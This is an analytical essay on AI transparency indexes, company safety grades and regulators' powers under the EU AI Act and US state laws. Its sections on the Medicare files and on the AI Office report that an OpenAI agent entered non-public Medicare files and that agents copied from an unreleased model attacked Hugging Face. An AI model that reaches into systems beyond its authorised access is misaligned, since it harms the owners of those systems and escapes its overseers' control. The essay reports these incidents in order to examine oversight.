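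Copyright lawsuits explain secrecy about training data better than security does. In 2024, the average score for data access fell from 20% to 7%. It was the only topic to fall, and almost all the others rose. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to legal risk, since a company that shares its data may reveal copyrighted, private or illegal material. Anthropic has since agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. In 2025, only IBM disclosed which licensed data it used, even though the press had reported many licensing deals. But copyright can't explain why companies also withhold figures on energy, cost and the number of users.

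Google said it lacked a standard method for reporting environmental effects. IBM and Writer reported theirs anyway, but they had more to gain and, since neither competes at the frontier, less to lose. In 2024, some companies told the index team that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. IBM advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with models "trained on pirated data". IBM gained points in all three parts of the index, while Writer gained most of its points on how people use its model.

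Wan and colleagues see the scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. IBM may already have wanted to show buyers that it was trustworthy, in which case the index gave it a detailed list of questions and a ranking it could win. The index would still have had an effect, but it would not work the same way on a company whose customers don't ask for this information. Even when customers do ask, the public may not benefit, since some companies told the team that they share more with customers than they can publish.

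Wan and colleagues also suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Five of the 13 companies in the index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked between fourth and ninth. Amazon came last in 2023, then gained 29 points in one edition, which fits this explanation.

The same pattern has simpler explanations. When a group is measured twice, the lowest scorers often rise and the highest often fall, partly by chance. A company that publishes detailed rules for users but keeps its training methods secret will also end up in the middle without aiming for it. The next edition could test this better. If companies mainly want to avoid the bottom, xAI, which tied for last place in 2025, has a strong reason to improve.

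### Safety grades and weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute also hopes that its grades will change companies' behaviour. Its announcement of the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called it a "win for transparency" that five companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. The announcement does not name the five or make clear whether each was new to the survey. Five companies also answered for the July 2026 edition, but by then the institute was grading nine companies instead of eight, and xAI had stopped answering.

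Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half had taken part, after showing little or no interest at first. Answering a survey is a form of disclosure, so their participation is a gain, but it doesn't show that any company became more careful. Tegmark also has a stake in the index being influential.

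Companies weakened their safety promises in the same period. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The institute now advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse these changes. Several leading companies had also abandoned bans on military use of their models.

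Publishing grades did not prevent this retreat. The four companies that weakened their pledges are the four with the highest overall grades, and Anthropic's grade for its safety framework went up. An overall grade combines so many practices that a company can make up for a weaker promise by writing a more detailed policy. When the leading companies all weaken the same promise, none loses its place in the ranking. The grades may still have slowed the retreat, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

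The improvements are just as hard to attribute to the scores. Five companies published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. A company that has to write a framework for a regulator will probably publish a better one even without a panel grading it.

Some companies reject the standard altogether. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose business users can add the safety controls they need. A company that can defend a bad grade to its customers this way has little reason to change.

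### From the index into law

An index that fails to persuade companies may still influence lawmakers, which the team also aimed to do in 2023. Wan and colleagues write that the first edition contributed to work on the EU's AI Act, which includes transparency rules for general-purpose AI models, and on the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress.

This is the team's own account of its influence. The index came out early enough that it could have influenced the European law, since it appeared in October 2023 and the EU enacted the law in 2024. But the team based its questions on existing research, which lawmakers and their advisers could also read, so similar wording in the index and a law would not prove that one came from the other. A draft that changed after the index appeared, or an official's explanation of how the drafters used it, would be stronger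 evidence.

Some of the index's influence may come through the people who work on it. Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the EU's code of practice and is the first-named author of the report on frontier AI that California's governor requested. His experience with the index presumably informed both, although its effect can't be separated from that of his other research.

The index can also help lawmakers write more specific rules. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies often misunderstood what an indicator required, even with written definitions, and that government transparency efforts can also lack specificity. A law that only tells companies to "disclose energy use" would have the same problem. The team has scored at least a thousand answers for each edition, so it has a good idea of where companies misread a question or find a way around it, and people drafting rules could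 use that knowledge.

EU rules now influence the index as well. The team designed its 2025 questions about training data to match the categories in an EU template that companies must use to publish a summary of their data. The code of practice also seems to have affected what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk listed in the code, to its safety framework. Wan and colleagues expect the legal duty to raise scores on training data in future editions. If they are right, the law will partly cause the next rise, even if the index helped to shape that law.

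### Separating the effect of an index from other causes

Research on earlier ratings suggests they can work. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kogen of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which ranked 26 large internet and telecommunications companies on their privacy and free expression policies. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the index had clear influence and could be a useful resource for social movements. Interviews can reveal why a company changed a policy, which scores alone can't do, but people who agree to discuss an index may be those who took it most seriously.

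Another study used a comparison group. Researchers first showed that facial recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested those three systems and added two new ones, from Amazon and Kairos. The original three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the two new ones had gaps about as large as those in the first test. If the technology had been improving everywhere, all five should have improved. The study covers only five systems, and it concerns accuracy, which outsiders can test directly, so a company can't improve its result just by writing a better answer.

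Comparing previously scored companies with newcomers on the transparency index gives conflicting results. In 2024, the returning companies scored only about one point higher than the newcomers. In 2025, they averaged 49.2 points and the newcomers 21.5. But seven of the nine returning companies in 2025 wrote their own reports, and none of the newcomers did. The two returning companies that didn't, Anthropic and Mistral, averaged 32, which is closer to the newcomers' average, but two companies are far too few to show whether the reports explain the gap.

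Any two editions of the index differ in more than one way. In 2024 the team changed how it collected information, and in 2025 it changed most of the questions. A better design would keep the same questions and companies for several years and collect the companies' answers the same way each time. When the team had to change a question, it could score both the old and new versions for one edition. The team should also record when a company first published each fact, as it did in 2024, so that readers could tell new disclosures from old ones that someone had just found.

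Even a perfectly consistent index would not show what companies would have disclosed without it. That would require a comparison group, and there are too few large developers to divide into two useful groups. The team could divide the questions instead. For example, it could write 200 questions, publish 100 chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. It would score both sets using only public documents, since asking a company about a secret question would reveal it. Competition and lawsuits should affect both sets about equally, so if companies later disclosed more on the published questions than on the secret ones, the index would be the most likely reason.

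This experiment could underestimate the effect, because disclosures about one topic can reveal information about another. For example, a company that publishes its training compute makes it easier for others to estimate its energy use. The team would also have to do twice as much scoring and give up company-written reports for the questions in the experiment. Those reports produced much of the new information in 2024, so the public might learn less from companies in the meantime.

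EU law offers an easier comparison because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but little else. If scores for training data rise in the next edition while scores for usage data stay low, the law will be a better explanation for the rise than the index, because the index covers both.

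## What can a regulator do that an independent monitor cannot?

A regulator can make a company answer a question and fine it for refusing or lying. The European Commission gained this power over developers of foundation models on 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. The Commission's powers go well beyond any access METR has negotiated, but by early December the Commission had used only the mildest, the written request for information.

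### The five powers in EU law

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the AI Act's two levels of duties for developers, which the Act calls providers. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, must also test those models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises all providers.

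A regulator's simplest power is to demand information. The Commission can request the technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether a provider complies. It must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The provider "shall supply" the information, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, and remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it. When Google declined to tell the Stanford team how much compute it had used, the team could only withhold a point. The AI Office can demand that figure, which the Act already requires providers to record in their documentation.

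Inspection is harder to start. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model, either because the provider's written answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The access can be deep. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions. METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, excludes the model's architecture.

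These rules cover access to a model, not searches of a building. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's account, explains that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. ChatGPT seems to be one such system. For the underlying model, officials have to rely on documents and technical access.

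Verification is the weakest of the five in the Act. Article 91 covers requests to the provider but does not mention the chip supplier or the electricity company, whose records could contradict the provider's. The AI Office would therefore have to check a training compute figure much as Epoch AI does, but with better data. It could count the parameters in the weights, demand the number of training tokens, and compare the resulting estimate with the training logs. A provider could still falsify the logs, but it would risk a fine.

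Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also order a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. These orders apply only to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it in the United States.

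The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include ignoring a request for information and giving a misleading answer. The Commission can therefore fine a company for a misleading answer even if its model complies with every other rule. Before deciding, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response.

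### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on requiring developers to publish information. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. No independent monitor has a right to those summaries. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

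Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. These penalties give legal force to documents that the Future of Life Institute's panel can only grade. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped companies from weakening their pledges to pause development, but it would have made them explain why.

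New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar publication duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days after discovery in California. The law also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

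Unlike the other two, Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. An auditor with a legal mandate would not need the company's invitation, whereas METR does. The public benefit will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and how much of the report is published. An outside evaluator can still have close ties to the company. Anthropic, for example, chose Accenture, with which it has a joint business group.

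The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses some of the same issues without legal force. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If followed, it would bring outside auditors to the largest companies more than a year before Illinois requires them. But it includes no penalty, and a company that dropped its auditor would mainly risk embarrassment. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that falsely claimed to be keeping its promises could face a court case if somebody found out.

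### Three ways to ask about training data

The Stanford index has more indicators on training data than on any other input. Twelve cover how a company acquired the data, three how it processed them, and five the resulting dataset, including its size and mix of languages. For each method of acquisition, such as crawling or licensing, Wan and colleagues ask for the five largest sources. They also ask what the company paid for licensed data and what instructions it gave the people who wrote examples.

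The AI Act requires a public summary of training data, for which the Commission has written a template. The Maltese data protection authority's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* describes the summary as an overview that lists the main collections of data. The AI Office can also demand information in private.

| | Stanford index | Public summary | AI Office request |
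|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes, but by August 2027 for models released before August 2025 | Yes |
| Size of the text data | A number | One of three ranges | The exact number |
| Websites copied | The five largest sources | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies | Crawling records, if needed to assess compliance |
| Licensed data | The five largest sources and the payment | Whether the company has licences, and for what type of content | The contracts, if needed to assess compliance |
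| Who sees the answer? | Everyone | Everyone | Officials and the experts they appoint |
| Penalty for a false answer | None in law | A fine | A fine |

The public summary gives the size of text training data only in three broad ranges: below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. IBM's 2.5 trillion tokens would fall in the middle range, whose upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, with about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens, would both fall in the top range, and no outsider could use that answer to estimate their training compute. A company that fully answers the Stanford team's question discloses more than the law requires it to publish.

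The summary discloses more about websites. A company that crawled a million domains of similar size would have to list about 100,000 of them, which would let many publishers check whether their sites were included. Companies need to name only five sources to satisfy the index, and most name none.

The AI Office can go further than either, but according to the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), it will not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance. A novelist who suspects that a company copied her book can use the summary as a lead, but she will probably still need to go to court to get proof.

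A legal duty doesn't guarantee an answer either. In August 2026, a year after the rule took effect, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or taken part in its informal compliance talks, according to Mondaq. Some may have been relying on the extra time allowed for older models. Still, the Stanford team cannot threaten a company with a fine for leaving an answer blank.

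### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Several reporting rules existed or were forthcoming, but probably none of them clearly covered the case.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
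| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful. A "serious incident" involves harm such as death, damage to critical infrastructure or a breach of EU fundamental rights law. |
| EU code of practice, signed by OpenAI | 5 days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if the incident was serious enough and involved a model the code covers. |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Probably not. The law covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. |
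| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No. It was not yet in force. |

A clearer duty to report could have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. It would have missed a 72-hour or five-day deadline on any of those dates, and a 15-day deadline if it found out before 26 August. None of these rules would have made OpenAI report in June or July, because each deadline runs from when the company finds out. Australia's data breach rules require whoever holds the personal information to report a breach. If the files contained any, the duty would have fallen on the government agency, which could not report the intrusion until it noticed it.

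Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, acknowledged in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Requiring companies to log and review their agents' activity would therefore have helped more in this case than a shorter reporting deadline.

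An outside monitor could have known even less. Incident databases rely on news stories, and testing OpenAI's public products would not have revealed what one agent did on one day. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face would not have revealed it either, because its terms did not cover any wider pattern of behaviour. A regulator could have asked OpenAI to list every case since the spring in which an agent had entered someone else's system. The list would still have depended on OpenAI's own records, but OpenAI could not have ruled the request out of scope.

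### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office began with a year of technical talks with providers rather than with formal orders. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The EU sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on the 26th, but Mondaq dates them to the 29th. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

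One set of requests concerned training-data summaries and copyright. The other covered how developers of leading models secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The AI Act requires developers of very capable models to test them, but the expectation that outsiders take part comes mainly from the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Virkkunen went a little too far when she told reporters that the Act obliges these developers to use outside experts.

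The Commission's language became sharper on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. As of 11 October, officials were still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48.

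On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any had happened in Europe. Virkkunen gave that date, according to ECO, but Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report, puts the questions in October. The Commission received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

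Bloomberg's anonymous sources expect formal investigations of both companies to open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. After four months, it has not announced any model evaluations, corrective orders or fines under these powers.

It is too early to call the AI Act toothless, because four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind and the Commission does punish large technology companies under other laws. In July, it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

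The expected investigations also face a legal difficulty, because the AI Act exempts some research and development done before a product reaches the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. Developers of models with systemic risk must still assess the risks of developing them, and Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to do so. If the Commission or a court reads the exemption broadly, the EU will have much less power over internal models than the list of access rights suggests.

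### What regulators know and the public doesn't

The AI Office may now know things about more than 30 companies that no monitor has found out, but it has not published the companies' names or answers. Providers submit their documents through a secure platform, which the European Commission says keeps them confidential. The implementing regulation also forbids the Commission to disclose business secrets it obtains for its proceedings, except under special conditions to those who need them for a defence. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymous yearly totals and summaries.

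Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help others repeat the attack. But the secrecy also makes the regulator hard to judge. If the AI Office accepts a weak answer about safety testing, outsiders will be unable to object because they won't have read it. The Stanford team, by contrast, publishes every report it scores, so readers can challenge each point.

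Regulators also lack the equipment and staff to do this work. etailment reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. A public authority could require access to records like those METR read, but without free credits from OpenAI it would have to pay for staff or AI models to read them.

Virkkunen admitted in November that Brussels had received incident reports but had no overall picture. Although the law gave the AI Office a right to the information, she said Brussels had learned of some cases from the press.

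Politics may also keep a regulator from using its powers. Trump accuses the EU of targeting American companies with its technology laws, and a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic could worsen that dispute. Officials who have to weigh a fine against trade relations may prefer to ask the company more questions. An independent monitor has no trade relations to protect, although it may worry about losing access or funding.

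### The case against mandatory oversight

Opponents of mandates usually object first to the cost. A company that could be fined for an incomplete reply will have lawyers check every sentence, as Mondaq advises. This takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of Google's, so a badly designed law could protect the large companies it was meant to control. California's revenue threshold removes much of this problem there. The EU's basic duties apply to much smaller developers, but the burden need not be excessive. AI21 Labs and Writer, both small for the industry, wrote their own reports for the Stanford team although no law required it.

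A mandate can also write the wrong practice into law before anyone knows which practice is right. SB 53, for example, uses training compute to define a frontier model. If Anthropic's reported statement about its training compute is accurate, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall outside that definition, even though the law was less than a year old and Anthropic is clearly one of the companies it was written for. The EU's lower threshold would probably still cover many of them.

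Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that lawmakers provide a way to change both the numbers and what they measure. They also argue from the history of the internet that early choices are hard to reverse. That history supports acting early as much as it supports waiting, because companies' early habits can become just as hard to change. The best reply to critics who want to wait is probably to put the duty to inform in the law and leave the technical tests to guidance that officials can revise, as the AI Act partly does through its code of practice.

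Leaks are a more serious danger. An authority that can demand a model's weights becomes another place where spies could steal them. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider an expert's security arrangements before making an appointment, and may end the appointment if those arrangements become inadequate. The Commission may also evaluate a model through an API, so officials need to copy the weights only when the question requires it. These precautions reduce the risk but cannot remove it, and the critics would be right about a regulator that asked for more than it needed.

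A regulator can also be captured, gradually coming to serve the industry it supervises. The AI Office works mainly through private talks with companies, and independent experts drafted the code of practice after consultations that included the industry. Officials who depend on developers to explain the technology may also come to see its risks as the developers do. The implementing regulation provides some protection when experts are appointed. The Commission must consider whether they share ownership, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture would have difficulty meeting this standard for an evaluation of Anthropic. The company can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

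Those independence rules don't cover the officials who run the talks. But the risk of capture is a reason for more outside scrutiny of the regulator, and monitors face that risk too. METR also depends on good relations with companies, and it has no regulatory power to use if one of them ends the relationship.

Mandates may also make companies less candid, though this is perhaps the objection with the least evidence for or against it. OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against giving METR more transcripts if a fine had depended on their contents. But OpenAI was free to exclude the questions that mattered most for preventing another incident. A legal duty to answer them might make OpenAI more guarded, but today the public has only the company's own account.

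### Why regulators still need outside researchers

The AI Act gives outside researchers a formal role. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, advises the AI Office (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the panel needs information from a company for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it. The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation of the model. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out that evaluation without an open call for candidates.

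A regulator can therefore use research based on public evidence to demand answers from a developer. Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a new model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its developer has not notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Epoch AI can't make the developer confirm the number, but the panel could use the estimate to argue for a request, and the AI Office could then demand the training records. Even an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of three would be enough to justify the request, though not a fine.

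The California report recommends a similar combination under the motto "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues want companies to publish information to clear standards and outsiders to be able to check it. They also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and good-faith evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release. They draw partly on the history of consumer products and energy, where they found that policy worked better when it used the industry's expertise but also had independent ways to check its claims.

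SB 53, which California passed three months after the report, adopted the publication duties, whistleblower protection and incident reporting but left out most of the verification. Companies must describe their use of outside evaluators but don't have to use any, and independent researchers get no safe harbour. A researcher who suspects that a company's published safety report is false can tell the attorney general, but the company can still close the account she used to test its model.
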